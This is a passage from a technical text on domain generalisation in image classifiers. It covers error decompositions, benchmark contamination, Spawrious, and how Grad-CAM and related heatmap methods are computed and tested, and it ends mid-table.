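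Coloured MNIST shows why the distinction matters. Two networks can both classify digits by colour, even if the representation in one contains only colour and the representation in the other also contains shape. The table gives the error rates that follow from the design of the dataset.

| | Colour only | Colour and shape |
|---|---|---|
| A: training domains | 15% | 15% |
| B: last layer refitted in the test domain | 10% | 10% |
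| C: one last layer for all three domains | 90% | 25% |
| D: actual error in the test domain | 90% | 90% |

The two networks have the same accuracy in every domain but need different fixes. For the first, C − B accounts for 80 points of the error, so only a new representation would help. For the second, D − C accounts for 65 points, so a better last layer would be enough. B is low for both because the refitted last layer can reverse how it uses colour to make predictions.

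Galstyan and colleagues applied the method to their own version of Coloured MNIST, in which every domain gives each digit class a different colour. Most methods had an error above 80% in the unseen domain, although their errors in the training domains and after refitting were close to zero. The representations looked alike across the training domains but not in the unseen one. With one weak penalty, the error came at first from a failure to fit the training data and later from the other three parts, but the total didn't show this change because it stayed above 70% throughout training.

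On Camelyon17, the largest part of the error for the better networks was usually B − A, so their features did not separate tumour from healthy tissue well enough at the new hospital. Galstyan and colleagues then froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only a last layer. The error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from random starting weights. Much of that gain may come from the pretraining and the different network. IRM did slightly worse than ordinary training on the same frozen features, with an error of 8.1%.

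These measurements need labels from the test domain, so a developer can use them to study a held-out domain but not a truly new one. They also assume that the classes are equally common in every domain. B and C are only estimates, because a standard fitting procedure may miss the best last layer. At the validation hospital, for example, the estimated minimum error was 12.3%, but one of the trained last layers had an error of 9.7%.

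### Test domains in the pretraining data

A domain held out of training may still be familiar to a network that was pretrained on other pictures. Networks for PACS are usually pretrained on ImageNet, which consists of photographs. Ordinary training reaches 97.8% accuracy when photographs are the test domain and 78.0% when cartoons are. Photographs may be easier to classify anyway, but the network has also been trained on more than a million of them during pretraining.

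The problem is greater for models pretrained on images from across the web. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues as evidence that the apparent success of these models in new domains often comes from contamination, meaning the pretraining data already covered the test domain.

Results from Dong and colleagues fit this explanation. They tested CLIP, a model pretrained on web images and their captions, without training it on any of the benchmark's domains. On the videos of actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters, CLIP reached 91.1%, compared with 71.0% for the best method trained on video and sound from the other domains. On the kitchen videos, recorded with a wearable camera, CLIP reached only 33.0%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary training. The web has many cartoons and animal pictures and probably far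 fewer close-up videos of people's hands at work. The kitchen task also requires finer distinctions between actions, so gaps in CLIP's pretraining data may not be the only reason for its lower score there.

A high score on a contaminated test can still predict the model's performance in use fairly well if the pretraining data also cover the domain where the developer will use it. The score is a poor guide to performance at a hospital whose images have never been on the web. A better test for that case uses a domain whose data no outsider could have collected, or one that did not exist when the model was pretrained.

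### Benchmarks that reward spurious features

On many benchmarks, networks that are more accurate in familiar domains are also more accurate in unfamiliar ones, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. If networks often failed because they used spurious features, a network that fits the training domains better should sometimes do worse in new ones. Some researchers have therefore taken the pattern as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

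In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) blame the benchmarks instead. If the link between a spurious feature and the label does not weaken enough in the test domain, using the feature raises accuracy there too.

In the training distribution of Coloured MNIST, colour gives the right label 85% of the time and shape 75%. A classifier that follows colour on a randomly chosen share w of the pictures and shape on the rest therefore has a training accuracy of 75 + 10w per cent. If colour is right r% of the time in the test domain and shape is still right 75% of the time, its test accuracy is 75 + (r − 75)w per cent. Greater use of colour always raises training accuracy, but it lowers test accuracy only if r is below 75. With r = 80, the classifier that uses only colour gets the highest score on the benchmark, whereas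 with r = 10, any use of colour lowers the score.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives a similar condition for a useful test. The correlation between the label and its non-causal features must reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. Benchmarks that meet this condition do not show a strong positive correlation between accuracy on the training domains and accuracy on the new domain. A developer can check a benchmark by training a range of networks on it and plotting one accuracy against the other. If the points lie close to a rising line, high accuracy on the new domain is not evidence that a network ignores non-causal features.

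An overall rising line can also hide failures. Suppose colour predicts the label correctly for 95% of the pictures in one half of a test set and 60% in the other. Over the whole set it is correct 77.5% of the time, so following colour helps slightly, but in the second half it lowers accuracy by up to 15 points, from 75% to 60%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for such subsets. In widely used benchmarks, the method found subsets, some larger than half the test set, on which networks did worse the more accurate they were in familiar domains. A search for a negative trend will tend to find one, so the subsets are most convincing when their pictures share a recognisable property.

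Whether the line slopes up or down depends on training as well as on the data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) added wrong labels to the training data of the FMoW satellite images and a coloured version of MNIST. Accuracy in the familiar and unfamiliar domains rose together when there were few wrong labels, but with many, higher accuracy in the familiar domain went with lower accuracy in the unfamiliar one. On FMoW, the positive link remained if training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong labels.

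### Tests with a known spurious feature

Researchers can avoid the doubt about natural benchmarks by adding a spurious correlation to the data themselves. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) did this with medical data. When the added correlation was extreme and reversed in the test domain, ordinary training did worse than chance. Other methods did better, but still much worse than ordinary training did without the added correlation.

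*Spawrious* tests the same problem on realistic pictures with more than two classes. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to produce about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, and a captioning model to discard pictures without a visible dog. The classes are equally common, so class imbalance cannot explain a model's failure.

In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background. In the easiest of the three levels, 97% of the bulldogs in one training domain and 87% in the other are in a desert, and the rest are on a beach. The same percentages of Labradors are on dirt. In the test data, every bulldog is on dirt and every Labrador is in a desert. The difference between 97% and 87% is the only sign in the training data that the background is unreliable.

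In the many-to-many version, pairs of breeds share pairs of backgrounds. Bulldogs appear on dirt in one training domain and in the jungle in the other, and dachshunds do the reverse. Labradors and corgis alternate between snow and beach. In both domains, the background shows which pair a dog belongs to. At test time the two pairs swap backgrounds, so a network that uses the background to narrow down the breed will choose from the wrong pair.

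All six methods in the study reached 98% to 99% on new pictures from the training domains. On the shifted backgrounds, their averages over all levels of both versions were much lower and further apart:

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.1% | 70.2% |
| IRM | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| Group DRO | 63.5% | 72.6% |
| CORAL | 70.8% | 77.5% |
| CausIRL | 70.5% | 77.2% |
| MMD-AAE | 71.9% | 70.2% |

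With ResNet-50, CORAL beats ordinary training by more than seven points on this test, compared with less than one point on PACS in the DomainBed results. The test therefore separates methods that score similarly on natural benchmarks. But the ranking depends on the network, since MMD-AAE is the best method with the small network and no better than ordinary training with the large one. Lynch and colleagues also set the difficulty levels according to how badly ordinary training did, which may have made it look worse relative to the other methods. The shift is also more severe than most developers will encounter, because nearly every test image shows a dog on a background that was paired with other breeds in training.

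Because the design fixes which background goes with which breed, the errors can show whether a model relies on the background. In the hardest one-to-one level, dachshunds usually stood in the mountains during training and Labradors in the snow. At test, a model trained in the ordinary way misclassified bulldogs in the mountains as dachshunds, and its most common error was to label dachshunds in the snow as Labradors.

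## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Ordinary photographs lack the controlled backgrounds of *Spawrious*, so developers often use heatmaps to check whether a classifier relies on the background. A heatmap is an image overlay that shows how much each location supposedly contributes to a class score. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most popular ways to compute one. For example, *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) uses Grad-CAM as evidence that a plant-disease classifier relies on the diseased parts of a leaf and not on the background. Such evidence can mislead, because a heatmap can highlight the wrong locations.

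### Feature maps and the algorithm

A convolutional layer passes a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a *feature map* or *channel*. Each number in the grid is an *activation*, which measures how strongly the filter responds at that position. In VGG, a standard image network, the last convolutional layer produces grids of 14 × 14 cells. The grids keep the rough layout of the image, so an activation in the top left corner of a grid comes mostly from the top left of the image.

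Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, turn these grids into a heatmap in seven steps:

1. Choose a class and a convolutional layer, usually the last one.
2. Run the picture through the network and record the layer's feature maps and the class score y. This is the score before the network converts its scores into probabilities.
3. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every activation, which is the rate at which the score would rise if that activation increased slightly.
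4. Average the gradients over all locations in each channel. The average is the channel's weight.
5. At each location, multiply every channel's activation by the channel's weight and add up the products.
6. Replace negative totals with zero.
7. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by smooth interpolation and display it as colours.

With A_k(i, j) for the activation of channel k at location (i, j), and N for the number of locations, the formulas are

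α_k = (1/N) × sum over all (i, j) of ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, sum over k of α_k × A_k(i, j)).

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals because those locations probably belong to other classes in the picture. When they kept those totals, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. The method also takes little computation. It needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, whereas covering up one patch of the picture after another requires a forward pass for each patch.

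### One channel and two locations

Averaging the gradients in step 4 can discard important information. Suppose a layer has one channel and two locations, both with an activation of 1. The gradient is 3 at the first location and −1 at the second, so the channel's weight is (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

| | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM: activation × average gradient | 1 | 1 |
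| HiResCAM: activation × own gradient | 3 | −1 |

Grad-CAM gives both locations a score of 1. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) presents a variant, HiResCAM, that multiplies each activation by its own gradient and gives 3 and −1. If the class score is 3 times the first activation, minus the second, it equals 2. Removing the second activation raises it to 3, so the second location lowers the class score, even though Grad-CAM scores it as high as the first.

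Grad-CAM can also make the opposite error and miss evidence for the class. If the gradients at two locations are 3 and −5, their average is −1, so Grad-CAM leaves the whole map blank even though the first location supports the class.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights exactly the locations that raise the class score if the network has a single fully connected layer after its convolutional layers and the developer applies the method to the last convolutional layer. The fully connected layer computes the score as a weighted sum of all the activations from that convolutional layer, plus a constant. The gradient of the score with respect to an activation is that activation's weight, so each HiResCAM value is the sum of the terms from one location.

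Many common networks, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, average each feature map over all locations before the fully connected layer. Every location in a channel then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give identical maps at the last convolutional layer of these networks, and the guarantee covers both. Neither method has a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG, or for earlier layers.

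To measure the difference between the methods, Draelos and Carin therefore had to remove the averaging step from a ResNet and a DenseNet. Using everyday photographs, they compared each method's heatmap with a map of each location's true contribution. Grad-CAM's average distance from the true map ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and network. HiResCAM's distance was zero because its map is provably the true map.

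People may still prefer the less accurate heatmap. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps from the modified ResNet, and for most classes the workers more often chose the Grad-CAM map as the one focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of answers favoured Grad-CAM and 13% HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object is therefore the wrong test of a heatmap, because if a network recognises trains by the tracks, a correct heatmap should highlight the tracks.

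### Heat where the network has no input

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that cannot use the bottom of a picture, so any heat there is an error. They took a version of VGG whose last feature maps have 14 rows and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer. Each activation in the other five rows responds to a wide area of pixels, so the output still depends on much of the picture, but the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows (24% of the image) cannot affect it. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation pictures correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network with none of its weights set to zero.

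The researchers then made two sets of 100 pictures, each picture showing two animals of the same class, with one in the unusable zone. They joined parts of two photographs for one set and used an image generator for the other. To measure the error, they squared the heatmap values, added them up and took the square root, first for the unusable zone and then for the whole map. The table gives the first result as a percentage of the second. A uniform map would score 49%.

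| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ (gives more weight to positive gradients) | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Eigen-CAM (uses the main pattern in the activations and no gradients) | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

The cause is the same as in the example with two locations. If the gradients are 3 and 0, their average is 1.5, so Grad-CAM gives both locations a score of 1.5 although the second has no effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyze a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters and half its weights zeroed in this way. They prove that Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the picture isn't blank, including in the part the network cannot use.

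HiResCAM's maps had a different error in this experiment, as they were blank over the bottom 61% of the image although only 24% was unusable. Pixels in the rest of the blank area could affect the class score through activations higher up, but the heatmap could not highlight them. HiResCAM's guarantee does not extend to pixels either, because it concerns cells of the feature map, and the enlarged heatmap only suggests which pixels each cell depends on.

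### A middle course between averaging and keeping everything

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) places Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at opposite ends of a range, based on how much spatial detail they keep from the gradients. It arranges the gradients in a table with one row per location and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces each column with its average, which assumes that each channel matters equally at every location. HiResCAM keeps the full table. The paper's own method uses singular value decomposition to break the table into a sum of simple patterns, and keeps only the few strongest.

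Grad-CAM's approximation of the gradient table is provably never better than the one given by the single strongest pattern, and it is equally good only if that pattern is uniform across locations. The pattern is uniform at the last layer of a ResNet, where all three methods agree.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared the methods on 859 brain scans by dividing the share of heat inside the tumour by the tumour's share of the image. The median was 1.65 for Grad-CAM, 2.02 for HiResCAM and 2.19 for the new method at the same layer. But the new method omits much of the gradient, since even the five strongest patterns contain only 63% to 69% of the gradient's total squared size. HiResCAM keeps the whole gradient but locates tumours less well. A map that concentrates more heat in the tumour therefore may not better explain how the network computed its score.

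### Layer, resolution, colour scale and class

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because it still has a spatial grid and its features respond to complex patterns such as object parts. Earlier layers usually have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from them distinguish much less well between classes. In a ResNet, a developer who moves to an earlier layer for a finer heatmap also loses the guarantee.

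The smooth edges of a heatmap come from the enlargement and can make it look more precise than it is. In an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14 × 14 grid covers 16 × 16 pixels, and each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that an object needs to cover about four cells before the peak of a map can reliably fall inside it, which is 2% of the image on the finer grid and 8% on the coarser one. Their results for three kinds of brain tumour, from a network with an 8 × 8 grid, include tumours below this size.

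| Tumour | Average size in cells | Grad-CAM's peak inside the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Pituitary tumour | 0.90 | 1.3% of scans |
| Glioma | 2.47 | 9.4% |
| Meningioma | 2.98 | 46.9% |

When they combined the last layer with an earlier 30 × 30 layer, their own method's rate for pituitary tumours rose from 7.3% to 27.7%. Resolution doesn't explain the gap between gliomas and meningiomas, which are similar in size. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may use the swelling around gliomas, in which case a correct map would often peak outside the tumour.

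The colours can also mislead, because software usually rescales each map so that its highest value is 1. A map with values of 0.01 and 0.02 then looks the same as one with values of 10 and 20, and even very weak evidence produces a bright red spot. Rescaled maps show where the heat is in each picture, but not which picture has more evidence for the class. Dropping negative values also hides evidence against the class.

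The choice of class matters most when two classes look alike. Suppose a bird's wings add 4 points to the score of one species and its beak adds 2, while for a similar species the wings also add 4 and the beak adds nothing. The heatmap for the first species is brightest on the wings, although only the beak separates the two. Finer-CAM, reviewed in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), instead maps the difference between the two scores, so the wings would get 0 and the beak 2.

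A developer can unknowingly make the same switch by using the class probability instead of the score. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is a positive multiple of the gradient of the score difference, so the rescaled heatmap shows evidence for one class relative to the other.

### Heatmaps for transformers

Many recent image networks are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. They cut the image into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, called a *token*. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from all the other tokens to each token. A developer can arrange the patch tokens in a grid and apply Grad-CAM's formula, but a token in a late layer may contain information from anywhere in the image. Heat on a patch is therefore weaker evidence about that part of the image than heat on a cell of a convolutional feature map.

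The choice of layer also needs more care. Many transformers classify from a separate class token, so the last layer's output patch tokens don't affect the class score and their gradients are zero. The developer has to use an earlier layer for these models.

Some developers display the attention weights instead, since these show how much each token takes from the others. Eshghi and colleagues warn that a patch can receive a lot of attention without mattering for the final class. The usual way of combining attention weights across layers doesn't solve this, because it ignores the nonlinear steps between them. They recommend methods that trace the score back through every part of the network, such as one by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, but these require detailed access to the model and different rules for different designs.

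### Deletion and insertion

Most heatmaps come without a proof that they are correct, so researchers test them by changing the picture. *RISE* (2018) proposed two such tests. The *deletion* test removes the hottest pixels first and records the class probability after each step. If the hottest pixels matter most, the probability drops quickly, so a small area under the probability curve is good. The *insertion* test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the hottest pixels first. The probability should then rise quickly, so a large area is good.

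Deletion and insertion tests can contradict a judgement made by eye. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on 200 pictures of hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps were sharper and followed the fingers closely, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of the surroundings. Yet Grad-CAM did better on both tests, scoring 0.081 against 0.110 on deletion, where lower is better, and 0.888 against 0.774 on insertion, where higher is better. The network apparently used more of the hand than the sharper maps highlighted.

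But a good score on one test doesn't imply a good score on the other. If a picture shows two dogs and either is enough for the network to recognise the class, a map that highlights only one of them does well on insertion and badly on deletion. On the brain scans of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, their two-layer method ranked first of ten on insertion and seventh on deletion. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that two closely related measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One measures how far the network's score falls when only the highlighted inputs remain, and the other how far it falls when they are removed. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measure should depend on what the explanation is meant to show. A developer who wants to know whether a prediction would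 stay the same without the background should therefore use a test that removes it.

Results also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 heatmap methods on a ResNet-50 in *Back to the Baseline*. The methods' ranking under deletion changed depending on whether pixels were replaced with noise, a constant or a local average. They prove that this can happen even in a linear model. Suppose two inputs have values of 1 and 5 and weights of 2 and 1. Setting each to zero separately lowers the score by 2 for the first and 5 for the second, so the second ranks higher. Adding the same amount of noise to each instead changes the score twice as much for the first, which reverses the ranking.

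The ranking under insertion was more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from pictures very unlike the training data. A method can score well on these by quickly making a strange picture look normal to the network, even if it hasn't found the evidence in the original. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that a high insertion score does not show that the network reached its answer through the same internal steps as before. Even all-black images can produce high confidence. According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), neither test checks whether a map distinguishes a class from a similar one.

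One way to avoid unfamiliar pictures is to remove the hottest pixels from the training data and train a new network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that does this. Several heatmap methods did hardly better on it than a random ordering of pixels. But retraining produces a different network, which may learn to use evidence that the first one ignored.

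### Randomising the weights

A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and comparing the new heatmaps with the original. In a second test, they trained another network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

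Grad-CAM's maps changed in both tests. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by another method's to add fine detail, produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps may outline a bird convincingly, but a simple edge detector can do the same without a network or training data. A method that fails this test cannot help a developer find out what a particular network has learned.

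Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues repeated the first test on 60 brain scans and measured the rank correlation between the old and new maps, which is 1 if all locations keep the same order. After they randomised only the final classifier, the correlation was 0.27 for HiResCAM, 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.68 for Grad-CAM++. It was 0.92 for LayerCAM, which uses only the positive gradients at each location, and 1.00 for Eigen-CAM. LayerCAM's peak had fallen inside the tumour more often than that of any other existing method in the study, but this accuracy evidently depends mainly on the structure of the scan and little on the classifier.

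The test's outcome depends on the data as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation, which adds the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM, passed a version of the test that it had failed in the original study.

Passing both of the tests by Adebayo and colleagues shows only that a heatmap depends on the network's weights. The map can still highlight the wrong places. Grad-CAM passed both tests, but it highlighted animals that the network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues could not use. No check has become standard. Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on methods like Grad-CAM and found that researchers measure faithfulness, localisation and robustness under different protocols, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

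## What heatmaps reveal about reliance on a feature

A heatmap can mark the right locations without showing that the network relies on an invariant feature. Papers on domain generalisation often print Grad-CAM maps for a few test pictures, observe that the heat lies on the object and not on the background, and present this as evidence that the network has learned invariant features. This argument makes two inferences. The first is that the network relies on something at the highlighted location, which can be wrong because Grad-CAM makes location errors. The second is that the network relies on a stable feature there, which can be wrong even if the map is exact.

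### Maps for classes and maps for domains

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Domain-Specific Features Disentanglement for Domain Generalization*, trained one encoder to recognise the class and another to recognise the domain, with a loss that pushes the two sets of features apart. They drew Grad-CAM maps for pictures of dogs from PACS. The class encoder's maps mainly highlighted the dogs' faces, while the domain encoder's maps highlighted a wider area. The researchers concluded from the maps for cartoons and sketches that the domain encoder responds to the edge lines typical of those styles.

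But a sketch consists almost entirely of lines. A feature for the shape of a muzzle and a feature for pencil strokes would both highlight those lines, so the map cannot show which one the encoder uses. The maps from ordinary training also mostly highlighted regions related to the class. A developer who saw only those maps would have had little reason to worry, although ordinary training was two points less accurate on PACS (85.5% against 87.5%). The domains are mixed together in a plot of the class encoder's features, which is better evidence that the encoders separated the two kinds of information.

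*DomainDrop* (Guo, Qi and Shi, 2023) looks for domain-specific features by channel instead of by location. During training, a small classifier averages each channel over the picture and predicts the domain from the averages. A channel's contribution to the score for the correct domain is its average times its weight. The method switches off a third of the channels at a time, and is more likely to pick those with large contributions. With a ResNet-18, it raised accuracy on PACS from 81.0% to 86.7%.

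A Grad-CAM map of that domain score would use the same products of weight and activation. The channel score sums them over all locations, while the map sums them over all channels and so doesn't show which feature produced the heat.

### Different features in the same place

Suppose one channel responds to the shape of a dog's ear and another to the flat colouring typical of cartoons. On a cartoon dog, both have an activation of 1 at the ear and 0 elsewhere. Three classifiers weight them differently:

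| Classifier | Weight on ear shape | Weight on flat colouring | Heat at the ear | Score for a photograph of the same ear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The three maps of the cartoon are identical, and each correctly marks where the evidence is. A photograph lacks the flat colouring, and only classifier A would still give it the full score.

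The same thing happens in Coloured MNIST, where the colour is on the digit. A classifier that uses only colour and one that uses only shape both use the digit's pixels, but only the second still works in the test domain. In photographs, an animal's fur and outline also occupy much the same area, so heat on a cat does not show whether a network classifies by texture or shape. Similarly, a scanner's contrast affects the lungs as well as the edges of an X-ray.

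Heat outside the object is ambiguous too, because a network that uses the swelling around a brain tumour could work well in every hospital.

### Training on the difference between two maps

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, use heatmaps to change what a network learns. Their method needs an attribute label for every training picture, such as its background, and repeats four steps:

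1. Train one network to predict the class and a second to predict the attribute.
2. For each picture, compute a Grad-CAM map of the correct class in the first network and of the correct attribute in the second, and rescale both to run from 0 to 1.
3. Measure how similar the two maps are.
4. Add the similarity, times a weight, to the classification losses and update both networks.

The idea is that a class network whose heatmap differs from the attribute network's has to rely on different evidence. The table gives worst-group accuracy for two of the five similarity measures in the full evaluation. The two *Spawrious* columns cover the easiest one-to-one version and the hardest many-to-many version.

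| Method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | *Spawrious*, easy | *Spawrious*, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.1% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 54.9% |
| Group DRO | 63.8% | 86.0% | 90.3% | 54.4% |
| eX2L, mean absolute difference | 67.6% | 87.5% | 88.1% | 66.3% |
| eX2L, Jensen–Shannon distance | 66.9% | 85.1% | 87.7% | 38.0% |

The 12-point gain over Group DRO on the hard version is the most impressive result, but it depends on the similarity measure and varies between runs. Over three runs on the hard version, the standard deviation was 8.7 points with the mean absolute difference and 36.1 points with the Jensen–Shannon distance.

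Much of the improvement over ordinary training probably comes from balanced sampling. Medina and colleagues drew training pictures so that every combination of class and attribute was equally common. When they drew pictures at random, eX2L with the mean absolute difference fell from 66.4% to 5.4% on validation pictures from Coloured MNIST, and from 85.7% to 53.4% on Waterbirds. Balanced sampling removes the link between colour and label, which makes shape the better cue even without a penalty on the maps. Group DRO used the same sampling, so it is the fairer baseline. The comparison leaves out ordinary training on balanced samples, which would be fairer still.

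On Coloured MNIST, it is also hard to see how separating the heatmaps could separate the features. Medina and colleagues report that the class network's heat moved to the edges of the digits, but the edges are coloured too, so the network could still be using colour.

When the attribute is a background, the networks can satisfy the penalty while both still rely on the background. For example, one network could use the snow on the left of a picture and the other the snow on the right, so their heatmaps would not overlap even though both rely on snow. The penalty also updates the attribute network, which can lower the similarity by shifting the heat in its own map.

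Low overlap therefore does not show that the class network ignores the attribute. Measuring the representations is more informative. On Waterbirds, the distance between the average representations of pictures with land and water backgrounds was 20 for eX2L, compared with 128 for Group DRO and 144 for ordinary training. This suggests that eX2L removed information about the background, although representations with equal averages can still differ in other ways, as the earlier example of mean matching showed.

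### A planted marker, present and absent

Researchers can test heatmaps by planting a spurious feature at a known location. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by an AI model under Birchfield's direction, includes a small test of this kind. Two networks learned to tell cats from cars using 300 training pictures per class from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. One network trained on the original pictures, and the other trained on a version in which every car picture had a white square of 5 × 5 pixels in the top-left corner.

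The second network learned the shortcut. It was right on 98.0% of test pictures with the marker and 63.0% of those without it, while the first network scored 83.5% and 86.5%. Birchfield then counted how often the hottest point of a heatmap fell inside the marker's square, which covers 2.4% of the picture. The comparison includes a simple saliency map, which shows how strongly the score responds to each pixel.

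| Network | Test pictures | Saliency map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | Marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Clean | 56% | 92% |

On marked pictures, Grad-CAM detected the shortcut every time and gave no false positives for the first network. The 92% on clean pictures is more surprising, because Grad-CAM multiplies activations by weights, so a channel that responds only to the marker adds no heat where the marker is missing. Birchfield suggests that the network's internal processing still depends on the corner, and that averaging the gradients makes Grad-CAM less noisy than the saliency map.

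The scoring may also have contributed. When a map is blank, standard software reports the first cell as the peak, and that cell is in the top-left corner, where the marker had been. Birchfield does not explain how the test treats blank maps. The first network's score of 0% is evidence against a general error of this kind, but the second network may produce more blank maps when the marker is missing. Repeating the test with the marker in the bottom-right corner would help show whether the scoring contributed.

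Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, got a different result with sheep and cows. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on pictures in which the sheep had a red square in the bottom-right corner. The test pictures had no square, and the network often classified the sheep in them as cows. In the Grad-CAM map they show for one such mistake, the heat is mainly on the sheep, and nothing points to the missing square.

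The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Bacha and George did not report Grad-CAM maps for pictures with the square, where Birchfield's result is strongest. For pictures without the square, they show a single example, while Birchfield gives a rate, and 8% of Birchfield's maps for such pictures also peaked somewhere else.

The networks also differed. A pretrained ResNet-18 already has many features for animals, which can produce heat on a sheep whether or not the square is there. Birchfield's small network had learned all its features from 600 pictures. The sheep result is closer to what the formula predicts, and probably to what a developer would see with a standard pretrained network.

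This matters most when a developer inspects mistakes in a new domain. If a network has learned to rely on a hospital's tag and the new hospital's images have no tags, the heatmaps of the images it gets wrong can't highlight one. These heatmaps may look reassuring even though the network's reliance on the tag caused the errors.

Bacha and George therefore search the training pictures. They compute how the loss on the test picture would change with each of the network's parameters, and do the same for every training picture. If the two patterns of change are similar, a training step on that training picture would also lower the loss on the test picture. They then make a heatmap of the pixels in the training picture that this similarity depends on. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the heatmaps highlighted the square.

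A test of the method on CIFAR-10 used 1,000 pairs of training and test pictures. Taking one training step on a training picture with only its 20% most influential pixels kept lowered the test picture's loss by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The method can therefore find influential regions, but a person still has to recognise that a region such as the red square has nothing to do with sheep.

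### Better-placed heat and accuracy in new domains

If heat in the right place were a sign of stable features, moving it there should come with better accuracy in a new domain. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested this in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), using training methods with masks that mark the part of each picture that should matter.

The first experiment used artificial pictures of one or two crosses. A small box in a bottom corner indicated the correct class in training and the wrong class at test. Ordinary networks relied on the box and got an AUC of 0, meaning they ranked every pair of test pictures from different classes in the wrong order. Methods that moved the heat from the box to the crosses also improved accuracy.

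Two tasks with real X-rays gave a different picture. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the positive training cases came from one of two hospital collections. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive cases had the same X-ray view. Both links were reversed at test. The methods were:

- *Masked* training, which shuffles the pixels outside the mask.
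- *ActDiff*, which penalises differences between the representations of the original and the masked picture.
- *Adversarial* training, which makes those two representations hard to tell apart.
- *GradMask* and *RRR*, which penalise the network when its output responds to pixels outside the mask.

The table gives test AUC and the overlap between the mask and the same number of hottest pixels. The overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match is 1. The heatmaps come from input gradients, as in a simple saliency map.

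| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
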